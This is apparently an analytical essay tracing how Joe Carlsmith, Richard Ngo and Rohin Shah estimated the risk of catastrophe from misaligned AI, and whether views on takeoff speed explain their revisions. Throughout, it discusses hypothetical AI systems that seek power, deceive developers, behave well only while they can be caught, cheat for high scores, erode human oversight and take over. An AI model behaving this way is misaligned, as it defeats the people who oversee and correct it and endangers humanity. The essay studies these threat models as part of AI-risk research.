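Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy from 2019 to 2025. In April 2021 he gave the 5% estimate that Soares disputed, for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. By May 2022 his estimate was above 10%. He had calculated the 5% from his credences in six premises, so readers can work out which changes could have doubled it. A change in his view of takeoff speed is unlikely to have caused the increase, because takeoff speed affects only part of the calculation and Carlsmith talked about something else when he explained the increase.

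### The six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith argued that because power helps with almost any goal, such a system might seek it even if nobody wanted it to. He contrasted this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread and isn't cleverer than the people trying to contain it.

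As in the short version that Soares answered, each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems and afford to | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would behave safely in use are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
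| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His lowest credences were for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it meets. They might manage this by selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training and by limiting what the system can do afterwards. He was also unsure how often a dangerous system would look safe enough to deploy. It might deceive its developers, but he considered deception a fairly specific behaviour that people would be watching for.

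A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, but far less severe than humanity losing control of the world. Carlsmith thought the situation would look dire once AI had done that much damage, but that people might still respond well enough to prevent disempowerment.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat all of these numbers as tentative. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. With high-end values for the premises, he got about 40%.

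### Where takeoff comes in

Carlsmith distinguished between takeoff speed, discontinuity and the intelligence explosion. He also separated these from a "concentrated" takeoff, in which one group or one AI ends up far ahead of everyone else.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume any of these, though some people he had met thought the danger depended on some combination of them. He was concerned with whether humans as a whole lost power, whether to one AI or to many. He compared this to the position of chimpanzees, which are at our mercy even though no single human rules the world.

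He did think speed could make an important difference. A rapid takeoff leaves less time to learn from early failures, causes more upheaval in general, and makes a small lead more valuable. If AI capabilities double every month, a developer who is three months ahead has systems eight times as capable as its rivals', but the same lead would hardly matter if doubling took a decade. When he explained his 40% for disempowerment, he wrote that power-seeking that did a trillion dollars of damage was far from certain to go on to disempower humanity, especially in slower takeoffs.

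A slower takeoff should bring more "warning shots", in which a weak system tries to seize power and people stop it. Carlsmith thought relying on them was too optimistic. Like Christiano, he thought AI systems might behave well only while people could catch them. An AI may need much the same understanding to see the benefits of power as it needs to avoid getting caught. If so, the period in which AI misbehaves openly could be short even if its abilities grow gradually.

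People may also see the problem clearly and carry on, as they have with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and emissions were still a growing problem when Carlsmith wrote. He found the comparison sobering but not conclusive, since people have sometimes held back from useful technology. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power, and scientists have not gone ahead with human cloning.

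So Carlsmith considered slow takeoffs safer than fast ones but still dangerous. He didn't publish separate risks for the two in his report, or say how likely a fast takeoff was, beyond calling its plausibility "a very open question". His replies to Soares suggest that he leaned towards gradual progress. When Soares argued that small improvements in thinking could suddenly change what an AI can do, Carlsmith answered that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and that it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. But he found it plausible that a model ten times larger than the last could be dramatically more capable. He suspected that views on takeoff were an important source of their disagreement, and he wanted to know how Soares's pessimism would change if takeoff were slower. (Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, thought correction would be relatively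 easy without "foom".)

### The objection to multiplying premises

Soares also thought Carlsmith's method made his answer too low. Yudkowsky had earlier named this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". It happens partly because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If six premises each deserve 90%, multiplying them gives 53%. A cautious person who gives each premise 80% gets 26%, about half as much, even though no single estimate looks far off.

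People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The disempowerment premise, for example, is about a world in which developers have found alignment very hard, deployed dangerous systems anyway and let them do a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who pictures today's institutions will probably be too optimistic, because the institutions in that world have already failed several times. A catastrophe can also happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to.

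Soares would have preferred to ask how many things need to go right for people to survive. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, made a similar point by comparing the problem to board games, in which good players aim for positions from which they will probably win. He thought people should likewise ask how the world could reach a position in which nobody will deploy an AI that takes over. This would require every developer, including future ones, to behave well or be stopped. People who consider one AI system at a time can easily forget how many chances there are for something to go wrong.

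Carlsmith had expected some of these objections. He agreed that catastrophes could happen outside his six premises and said he would probably add a percentage point or two to the total for them. He also warned that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to be true. As a check, he made the three-premise version, and then reworded the argument to ask about the chance that people would be fine. He got about 5% every time. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, since he already knew his original answer, and he himself doubted that the exercise did much to remove the bias.

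Carlsmith told Lifland that asking about winning positions could bring in too many other subjects, such as people misusing aligned AI or disasters unrelated to AI. But he accepted that his report could have put more emphasis on the need to reach a state in which nobody deploys an AI that disempowers humanity.

*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) provides some evidence that splitting the argument into premises biases people's estimates downward. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, put the overall risk at 1%, but multiplying their median answers for the six premises gives only about 0.2%. The gap could also be a statistical artifact, because multiplying a group's median answers doesn't necessarily give the median of its overall estimates.

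Carlsmith's method can also produce higher estimates. Lifland multiplied credences for the same six premises and got 30%, and Soares got 77% from the three-premise version. Lifland put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at about 35–40% when including scenarios outside the premises, which added 5 to 10 points. The other 25 points of difference between Lifland and Carlsmith came from their credences in the six premises. They disagreed most about alignment difficulty, where Lifland gave 75%, and disempowerment, where Lifland gave 80%.

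One early commenter objected to Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5% without addressing his premises. The estimate implied 95% confidence that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was an awful lot. Carlsmith took the objection seriously, but he didn't find it forceful on its own and wanted to look at the detailed arguments. A similar thought later helped change his mind.

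### The rise above 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added notes to his report, in which he wrote that his estimate for 2070 had risen to above 10%. The notes included no new credences for the premises. In October 2023 he was still comparing the superforecasters' answers with his original ones.

Only two of the premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, could each have doubled the total on its own. Carlsmith initially put both at 40%, and raising either to 78% would have brought the total from 5.1% to 10%. If he had become certain that people could build such AI by 2070, the total would have risen to 7.9%, and certainty about the trillion dollars of damage would have had the same effect. Certainty about incentives would have raised it to 6.4%, and certainty that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe would have raised it to 5.4%.

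Carlsmith could also have raised his credence slightly in almost every premise. Credences of 75% for feasibility, 85% for incentives, 50% for alignment difficulty, 70% for damage and 50% for disempowerment give an overall probability of 10.6%. None of these is more than ten points higher than in 2021, so someone could make all of these changes without feeling that they had changed their mind about anything in particular.

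A change in his view of takeoff speed would have to be very large to double the total by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2021 he thought a fast takeoff was 20% likely, and that humanity would lose power in 80% of fast takeoffs and 30% of slow ones. He would then put the chance of disempowerment at 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%, or 40%, which is the figure in his report. To raise it to 78%, he would have to become about 96% confident of a fast takeoff. If speed also affected the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, as it probably would, a smaller change would be enough, but it would still have to be large. Nothing he wrote about the revision suggests that he had come to expect a fast takeoff.

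He might instead have changed his method. He could have kept the same probabilities for all six premises, stopped trusting the product of those probabilities, and reported a higher number without having learned anything new about AI. But if the premises were unchanged, catastrophes outside them would have to contribute about 5 percentage points for the total to pass 10%, and in 2021 he had allowed only one or two. So if he kept to the same argument, he must have come to think that at least one premise was more likely, or that there was much more danger outside the premises than he had supposed.

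### "Predictable updating about AI risk"

In May 2023, Carlsmith explained the rise in an essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He wrote that he had realised fairly soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low. He had given a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of AI by 2070, and dividing 5% by 65% gives a risk of about 8% if they do. This implied that he could look at machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion and feel 92% sure that everything would be fine. On reflection, he expected to be "more than 8% scared" in that situation.

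This explanation rules out an earlier arrival of AI as the main reason for the change, because his complaint was about the risk once such AI exists. If he still put the chance that such AI would be feasible at 65%, a total above 10% means he had raised his estimate of the risk given feasibility from 8% to more than 15%. But the explanation doesn't show which of the later premises he had got wrong. Being scared of a machine is compatible with having been too hopeful about alignment or about how people would respond to early disasters.

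Most of the essay is about how Carlsmith came to make the mistake. He had known the arguments for AI risk for years, but they had never felt real to him. He compared himself to a young man going off to war who would agree, if asked, that the trenches will be unpleasant, but who doesn't feel it until he gets there. He had expected rapid progress, but the language models of 2022 and 2023 still surprised him at a gut level. So did a paper in which 25 AI agents lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, although he would have predicted something like that if asked. Some of these experiences came too late to have caused the revision of May 2022, but they show the same habit of predicting something correctly and then feeling alarmed when it happened.

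He illustrated the problem with this habit using GPT-6, which was still hypothetical. Suppose somebody is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But because GPT-6 is far away, they may guess that they would only go up to 20% if it turned out to be scary smart, and so give an estimate of 18%. If GPT-6 does turn out that way, they jump to 50%, even though they had expected it to.

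Carlsmith argued that people who think consistently can't expect to become more worried on average, because if they did, they should be more worried already. They can still think they will probably move in one direction, as long as a small chance of a large move the other way balances it. He also argued that nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their estimate will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Somebody who shared the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Similarly, a person who is 99.99% sure of doom should see less than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

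By this rule, Carlsmith's doubling of his estimate was not very suspicious, because in 2021 he could consistently have given such a doubling a chance of almost 50%. In the essay, he wondered whether he had received enough worrying evidence to justify it. He answered "Maybe", but thought he might also have simply been wrong before. The better evidence that he had been wrong is that he disowned the 5% as soon as he looked at what it implied about a world with such AI.

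Carlsmith used a boat on a river to illustrate how people can grow more worried without having made a mistake earlier. The people in the boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they expect to pass a sign that says so. When the sign doesn't appear, the risk rises to 10%, although they still expect to live. Many people who think AI is probably coming and probably safe are in a similar position, and they should expect to get somewhat more worried as it approaches. But this can't account for Carlsmith's own revision, because even if he had become certain in 2022 that such AI was coming by 2070, his total would have risen to only about 8%.

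Carlsmith also considers in the essay whether he should trust his fear. A person with a phobia of flying knows they will feel sure of a crash once on the plane, and shouldn't raise their estimate in advance because of it. Carlsmith replies that his future self would have far more information about AI, and that he would defer to that self just as readily if it were less afraid. That is reasonable for when he meets such a machine. But when he revised his estimate, he was guessing how he would feel, based on no more information than his original premises were. The guess may have summarized his existing beliefs better, since people often notice that an answer is wrong before they can say why. Still, anyone who trusted his six credences in 2021 would want to know which of them the feeling had corrected.

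Carlsmith advised people in his position to "just say oops" and adopt the better estimate, without worrying whether the change made them look inconsistent.

### Later estimates

Carlsmith's later figures are too vague to show whether his estimate of the risk has changed again. In a shorter version of his report, prepared for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, he put the chance that he would live to see AI permanently disempower humanity at greater than 10%. That estimate covers his lifetime rather than the period up to 2070. It also doesn't include the condition that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but this makes little difference because he was very confident in 2021 that it would be.

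In October 2023 he wrote that the superforecasters' lower estimates had moved him somewhat toward them, but not much. He hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He was also unsure how far to trust their forecasts about the distant future, where their record is less proven.

His next statement came in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy the entire future of the human species. He gave no date by which this would happen, and "double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%, so his estimate may not have changed since 2022.

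Carlsmith said he had become more pessimistic about the situation. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, and it depended on either getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. Being lucky would mean that people could control superintelligent AI without first having to rush major scientific advances. Otherwise, they would need help from weaker AI systems. People would have little experience with these systems and would find their work harder and harder to check, and some of the systems might be working against them. People would also be unable to learn by trial and error from the most important failures, and companies and governments would be racing each other throughout.

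Carlsmith looked closely at the best available plan and found it "nowhere near good enough". Speed is part of his worry, since the plan would be much easier to carry out over decades than over months, but he didn't say that he now expected a faster takeoff. He wanted the world to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people understood far better how to do it safely.

Carlsmith's new job at Anthropic could influence his future estimates. He accepted shares in the company, at least for the time being, and acknowledged that both the shares and spending his days with people who work there might bias him. He arranged to write about AI risk without the company's approval, except when writing about his work there. When he joined, he thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, and he wrote that the company had a serious chance of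 playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment.

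## Richard Ngo

Ngo worked at DeepMind and then as a futurist at OpenAI, and now does AI research independently. He has written about takeoff since 2019 but seems to have published only one set of probabilities for catastrophe, a quick sketch from 2023 in which he put the chance of doom at 31%. He reported becoming more worried only once, in 2021, and gave a political reason for it. At the time, he expected a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did.

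### Six arguments for one conclusion

At an AI conference in January 2019, Ngo noticed how differently people explained their concern about AI. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he separated six arguments, each of which a person could accept without the others. Only the first, which he attributed to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, relied on a very fast takeoff. According to this argument, a superintelligent AI would pursue some goal as hard as it could, nobody can write down human values precisely enough to make that goal safe, and AI would pass human level too quickly for anyone to correct the mistake.

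The second argument was that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal, even a good one. The third, which he took from Christiano, was that competition would push companies and countries to hand the economy to AIs they couldn't understand. The others were that perhaps no human can be trusted with enormous power, that people might misuse AI, and that anything so important deserves attention.

Ngo did not find the number of arguments reassuring. He wrote that a field keeping its conclusions while its reasons change is a warning sign that people are defending what they already want to believe. But he also saw an innocent explanation. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people might have feared deliberate use, accidents, political upheaval or a runaway chain reaction, and they would have been right to worry.

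In the discussion that followed, Ngo said that more safety researchers seemed to expect a slow takeoff than in the past. An early contributor to the field objected that many of the supposedly new arguments were old ones that people had emphasised less. Ngo replied that he had still found more change than he expected, and that this slightly lowered his confidence that AI safety was important. He also pointed out that the field's arguments could shift because newcomers brought their own reasons, even if nobody changed their mind. His warning is therefore hard to apply to a whole field, and easier to apply to one person whose reasons change while their conclusion doesn't.

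### Takeoff in 2020

Ngo later decided that several of the six arguments were really one, which he set out in *AGI safety from first principles* (September 2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He argued that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will pursue large-scale goals, that those goals will by default conflict with what people want, and that the AIs will then gain control of humanity's future. Takeoff speed matters only to the last premise. Ngo listed it as one of several factors affecting whether people would lose control, along with how well people could see what AIs were doing, how tightly they restricted the AIs, and how well they cooperated with each other.

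Ngo was most confident that people would build such AIs and next most confident that misaligned ones would take control. He was less sure that the AIs' goals would conflict with people's, and least sure that the AIs would have large-scale goals at all. He gave no probabilities, and the ranking barely limits what his combined probability could be. Credences of 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% would fit it and multiply to 58%, but so would 80%, 50%, 40% and 20%, which multiply to about 3%. His biggest doubts were about the AIs' goals, and a change of mind about takeoff speed would do little to settle them.

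That November, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo examined Christiano's answer to the argument from chimpanzees. The answer assumes that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at building up a culture if evolution had selected for that, and that AI developers will not overlook equally simple improvements to their own systems. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%, though he found it very hard to define either precisely. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 15%.

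One of Ngo's reasons for doubt was that culture depends heavily on accurate copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before somebody gets it wrong, and at 95% it passes through about twenty. A small improvement in ability can therefore greatly increase how much a species accumulates, and he thought AI might make similar leaps. He also thought developers could miss an important idea for years, as most of the field did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version of them. This might be especially likely in modern AI, because the training process works out most of the details and developers don't understand the result very well. If they found the missing idea only after computing power had grown a great deal, the jump could be larger.

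All this moved Ngo only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. He thought that settling the dispute would have few implications for safety work, because Christiano's "slow" takeoff is already much faster than any mainstream forecast. He would rather have called both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views fast and compared them with Hanson's, in which AI merely moves the economy onto a steeper growth curve. He was discussing research priorities, not the chance of catastrophe. But someone with this view of takeoff has less reason than most to expect a researcher's risk estimate to change much after moving from Yudkowsky's view to Christiano's.

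A reviewer quoted in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* thought takeoff speed mattered a great deal to a different question, whether anyone can influence the distant future by shaping the first advanced AIs. If one AI quickly takes charge, its goals matter enormously, but if many generations of AI gradually come to make up most of the economy, the effects of changing the first generation are much harder to predict.

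### The 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky

Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) debated the difficulty of alignment in online chats that September. Ngo expected people to use the first AIs of roughly human level to create great wealth and make scientific advances, and to take the dangers of AI much more seriously by then. Yudkowsky thought it would probably take less than five years to get from such AIs to ones that would destroy the world if given more computing power. Ngo said he was quite uncertain how long this would take.

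Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed more about what people could do with AI before anyone built one that would try to take over. Ngo imagined an AI that was very good at scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days but forgot what it was doing over a month, because nobody had trained it to work for that long. He thought AIs with limits like this might help solve alignment in time. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming dangerous, but he thought alignment research would need much more dangerous abilities.

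*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021) reproduces a document Ngo wrote later that month, with other people's comments. He expected AIs to become superhuman at mathematical proof, programming and many kinds of scientific research while still well short of general intelligence. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous claim about prime numbers) before the world ended, but not with the idea of one designing nanomachinery before then. Both men's views are therefore consistent with superhuman AI mathematics.

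Ngo wrote that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before OpenAI's GPT models. He now thought that AI could progress gradually from memorising patterns to understanding the world, though he admitted that he deserved less credit for a view he had adopted after seeing the evidence. In 2020 he had used his point about copying to suggest that AI might improve in leaps. In 2021 he used the same point to argue that humans made their leap because they acquired a culture and chimpanzees didn't, whereas AIs learn from human culture from the start and so can't gain much by acquiring it later.

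Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, replied that other skills might produce similar leaps. For example, an AI that makes fewer mistakes per step can complete much longer chains of reasoning. Suppose an AI gets each step right 99% of the time. It will complete a hundred steps without an error about 37% of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, that figure rises to about 90%. This is a good reason to doubt that starting with human culture rules out sudden gains.

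Ngo expected a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did, but he ended the document more worried than he had been before their debate. He thought governments and society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting Covid, and that AIs would give people increasingly convincing examples of misalignment. Such examples are one of the main advantages of a gradual takeoff, and he had already taken them into account when he concluded that he couldn't be optimistic about the policies he had in mind getting the effort they needed. Yudkowsky's arguments about how AIs would pursue goals had persuaded him less than he expected. He didn't say how much his estimate of the risk had risen, and he expected his views to stay unsettled for a while.

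### The 2023 sketch

Ngo gave his probabilities in a reply to Christiano's "My views on 'doom'". He kept them deliberately basic, deriving them all from three estimates. He gave a 33% chance that the future wouldn't fit any of his categories very well. If it did, he gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from misuse, such as people using AI to make weapons. If there was no such catastrophe, he thought it 60% likely that people would solve alignment before AI could take over the world and 40% likely that the takeover would come first.

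| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fits none of the categories | | 33% |
| Catastrophe from misuse | 67% × 10% | about 7% |
| AI takeover | 67% × 90% × 40% | about 24% |
| Fine | 67% × 90% × 60% | about 36% |

Ngo put the chance of doom, which covers both takeover and misuse, at 31%, with takeover alone at 24%. He gave 36% to fine outcomes and 33% to unclassifiable ones. He thought many humans would live fairly reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers, so he put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%.

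Takeoff speed isn't one of the three inputs. It could have influenced the 40%, since a faster takeoff leaves less time to solve alignment, but the only influence Ngo mentioned was how people decide to deploy AI. Each ten-point change in the 40% changes his estimate of doom by about six points, so if he came to expect a slower takeoff and lowered the 40% to 30%, the estimate would fall from 31% to 25%.

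The arithmetic supports Ngo's guess that his numbers resembled Christiano's mostly because such figures contain little information. Ngo set aside a third of his probability for futures he couldn't classify, while Christiano, who gave AI takeover 22%, did not. If the future fits Ngo's categories, his estimate for takeover is 90% × 40%, or 36%, which is no longer very close to Christiano's.

The estimates show one real disagreement, over the chance of irreversibly damaging the future without an AI takeover. Christiano left 24 percentage points for this, and Ngo left about 7. Ngo explained that he thought the world was very robust and that derailing it would take active effort. Some of Christiano's 24 points might belong in Ngo's unclassifiable third, but Ngo's explanation fits his lower number. Ngo agreed when Christiano replied that his own credences added little to his basic stance that takeover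 is a real possibility and that the world is better protected against extinction than against losing control.

Ngo called the unclassifiable third "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about uncertainty that people can't measure with probabilities. The 33% was Ngo's estimate of how likely his list was to be inadequate, not of how good or bad the missing futures would be. If all of them were disasters, his total for doom would be 64%, and if none were, it would stay at 31%. That range is too wide to help much with a decision that depends on the exact risk. He could have divided the third among his other categories to get a single number, but he would have known no more about the future.

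### Ngo's doubts about p(doom)

In 2026 the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed Ngo, who had left OpenAI, for the podcast Manifold. Ngo still expected gradual progress. He preferred to ask how long an AI can work competently at things humans can do, from ten seconds to a day or a month, and expected this length to keep increasing over the next 10 or 15 years. After GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, he had started talking about the world becoming "pretty crazy" within a decade. He now thought it was taking longer than people expected to make AIs that could work reliably on their own, especially when clever people tried to cheat them.

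Ngo told Hsu that p(doom) was badly defined. He compared estimating it to trying in 1500 to predict the date of the industrial revolution, when nobody knew what an industrial revolution was. People also disagree about whether someone who uploads their mind to a computer has died, and whether humanity never leaving the solar system would be a catastrophe. He thought anyone who understood doom well enough to give it a probability would be about halfway to preventing it. He would rather ask about "p normal", the chance that the next few decades bring less change than the last century did. He expected far more change than that, and found it very hard to say how likely that change was to go well.

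He also criticised Yudkowsky's use of probabilities. Yudkowsky assigns credences to hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. Ngo thought the hard part was coming up with the right hypothesis, and that perhaps nobody had done so yet. His unclassifiable third in 2023 was one way to allow for this. Explicit credences can still expose a mistake, as Carlsmith's 5% did.

Ngo gave Hsu no new estimate of the risk. His 2023 figures can't show a trend because he gave no comparable ones before or after. In 2021 he said that his estimate had risen that year and explained why, but he didn't say where it started or finished. Readers can't infer an estimate from his manner either. He described himself as "a fairly happy guy", but when one of the interviewers suggested that he was fairly optimistic, he answered that the extreme scenarios were plausible too, and said he sometimes wondered whether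 he should sound more pessimistic to get his meaning across.

When interviewers asked Ngo for a plausible doom scenario, he described one that could happen gradually. A political conflict inside the United States or China leads people to use AIs more and more across the government. The AIs come to control most important policies in practice, weaken human oversight and persuade many of the people around them. Over time, their decisions push humans out of the economy and put copies of AIs in charge of important institutions. The AIs might be kind, immoral or actively cruel, and there might never be a moment when humanity loses control. That would make his 2023 calculation harder to interpret, because it depends on whether people solve alignment before AI takes over, and there may be no way to say which came first if the takeover has no clear date.

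## Rohin Shah, Ben Garfinkel and Nick Bostrom

Shah, Garfinkel and Bostrom have each said either that gradual progress in AI makes catastrophe less likely or that they find gradual progress more plausible than they used to. If takeoff speed strongly affects the risk of catastrophe, their estimates of that risk should be low or falling. Shah's estimates are low, and he gave gradual takeoff as his main reason, but he already expected a gradual takeoff when he published his first estimate. Garfinkel and Bostrom moved towards expecting gradual takeoff, but neither seems to have published comparable estimates from before and after.

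### Shah's 90%

In August 2019 Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told AI Impacts in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) that he was about 90% confident things would go well by default. He meant that advanced AI would not drive humans extinct by pursuing goals that conflict with theirs, even if longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) did nothing more to prevent it. His estimate left out other dangers, such as people misusing AI, and he hadn't yet adjusted it for other researchers' views.

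Shah's most important reason for optimism was gradual takeoff. He expected AI to fail in small ways before it could fail in ways that killed everyone, and he expected researchers to fix the underlying problem instead of patching over it. His example was fairness, which became a large field of research after people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. He also thought AI would become easier to understand as it improved, because it would learn concepts people use, such as deception. He doubted the assumption, made in most of the classic arguments, that future AI would divide neatly into a goal and an intelligence that pursues it.

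Shah called takeoff "definitely a crux". He thought the chance of doom would be 70%, or perhaps more, if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. He trusted this number even less than his others.

He preferred the word "gradual" to "slow" because he didn't mean that takeoff would necessarily take a long time. He pictured an AI twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then one four times. He would be pretty worried about a discontinuity, for example if the twice-as-capable AI existed for a few months and then somebody deployed an AI ten thousand times as capable as a human.

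### From 5% to 9%

In the discussion under Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019), a post about the interview, Shah explained that his 10% estimate was the risk without any action by longtermists. If their work halved the risk, he said, his overall estimate would be 5%, a figure he described as even more made up than the 10%.

Shah then wrote that he had been thinking about discontinuous takeoffs and was pretty pessimistic about them. He thought this should maybe raise the 10% by 5 points and the 5% by 4 points. Another commenter did the sum and asked whether his overall estimate was now about 9%, in which case people might have to stop calling him an optimist. Shah replied about the "optimist" label but didn't confirm the 9%.

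The increase doesn't reflect a new view of takeoff. In the interview, Shah had already said that a sudden jump was much less likely than gradual progress and would probably be fatal. He apparently raised his estimate because he had left such jumps out of his total or given them too little weight. The 5% and the 9% are both estimates of the risk from misalignment if longtermists do their part. The 10% is an estimate of something else, so comparing it with the later 5% would wrongly suggest that Shah had become more hopeful.

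Shah's numbers are enough to estimate both branches of the formula, which is rare. If a discontinuous takeoff carries a 70% risk and contributes 5 percentage points to his total, he must have thought it about 7% likely. The other 10 points come from gradual takeoffs, which would then be about 93% likely and carry a risk of about 11%. Someone who accepted both risks but thought a discontinuous takeoff two-thirds likely would put the total at about 50%, close to Shah's guess about MIRI's researchers. Their disagreement about takeoff alone could therefore explain most of the difference between their estimates, although Shah was also more confident that AI researchers would fix problems as they came up.

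He also seems to have thought that safety work would help less in a discontinuous takeoff. In his figures, longtermists remove half of the risk from gradual takeoffs (5 points out of 10) but only a fifth of the risk from discontinuous ones (1 point out of 5).

All of these figures are imprecise. Shah said that at another time of day he might have answered 80% or 95% instead of 90%, which means a risk of anywhere from 5% to 20%. With a range that wide, an increase of four or five points could go undetected.

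### Whether people would fix the problems

Gradual progress makes people safer only if they respond to what they see. The interviewers asked Shah whether competition would push companies to build more powerful AI despite failures. He answered that an AI out of its makers' control would destroy them too, so they would gain nothing by deploying it first, whereas a country can gain by being the first to build a nuclear weapon. He also doubted that a developer could ever say it had won the race.

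One commenter objected that if humanity went extinct, even China and India would bear less than half of the harm to people now alive, and most countries less than 1%. The commenter added that hardly any government counts the loss of future generations, and concluded that governments and companies would take some care to avoid extinction, but far less than they should. Shah agreed and said this was why he worked on alignment. He thought an altruistic world would keep the risk below 1%, so the 10% risk he estimated was already far too high by that standard.

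Another researcher raised the more worrying objection that people might notice early on that AI systems deceive them, try to fix it and wrongly believe they had succeeded. If the AI was getting smarter at the same time, their experience might not help much, and only one developer would have to make the mistake. Shah replied that after a few failures people would at least know to expect deception, and that shareholders, governments and staff would restrain a reckless leader. But he accepted that the scenario could happen, and thought the two of them might not disagree much about how likely it was.

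This objection applies even if developers are careful. A gradual takeoff gives them more attempts at a fix, but they also need a way to tell a real fix from one that only makes the AI better at hiding its behaviour.

### Shah's later statements

In *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, a Future of Life Institute interview with Lucas Perry, Shah repeated the 5% and 10% and called them his "cached" answers. He said he would probably come up with something different if he worked it out, but was too anchored on the old numbers to do so on the spot. The figures left out the percentage points he had earlier added for discontinuous takeoffs. He gave no reason to think that addition was wrong, so he had probably just gone back to the figures he remembered.

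He also considered a world in which nobody tries to address these problems and companies deploy AI even after it obviously causes harm in training. He guessed that the chance of extinction would then be between 33% and 70%. The top of that range matches his 2019 figure for a sudden jump. This makes sense if gradual takeoff helps mainly by giving people a chance to react, since people who never react don't benefit from the warning.

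| Date | Assumption | Shah's estimate of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | No further action by longtermists | About 10% |
| August 2019 | AI passes from below human level to far above it in a week | 70% or more |
| Discussion after the interview | Longtermists act | About 5%, or 9% with discontinuous takeoffs added |
| 2021 | Longtermists act | 5% |
| 2021 | No action by longtermists | 10% |
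| 2021 | Nobody tries to address the problem | 33–70% |
| 2023 | None stated | Anything from 1% to 50% seems justifiable |

The last entry is *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and trying to fairly hear out both AI doomers and doubters*, a 2023 podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Shah said his earlier numbers were more consistent only because people asked him so often that he had started repeating himself. His range described the positions a reasonable person could hold, and it includes his old estimates of 5% and 10%, so it doesn't show that his own estimate had risen.

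By December 2025 Shah was leading the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded that month and released in June 2026, he said he knew of no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default. He said developers might accidentally train AI to deceive them, but he would expect AI trained on week-long tasks to learn to cheat for a high score at the end of the week, which doesn't require taking over the world. He thought longer-term goals could still emerge, so the danger was worth working on. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised his view as "plausible but unlikely", which fits a probability of 5% or 10% but also many others.

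Shah still expected people to see many of the problems in advance. He admitted that an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, so safety methods that worked before that point would have to keep working after it. He also wasn't reassured by the good behavior of current models, because they can't yet do the things that worried him, such as reasoning in ways people can't follow.

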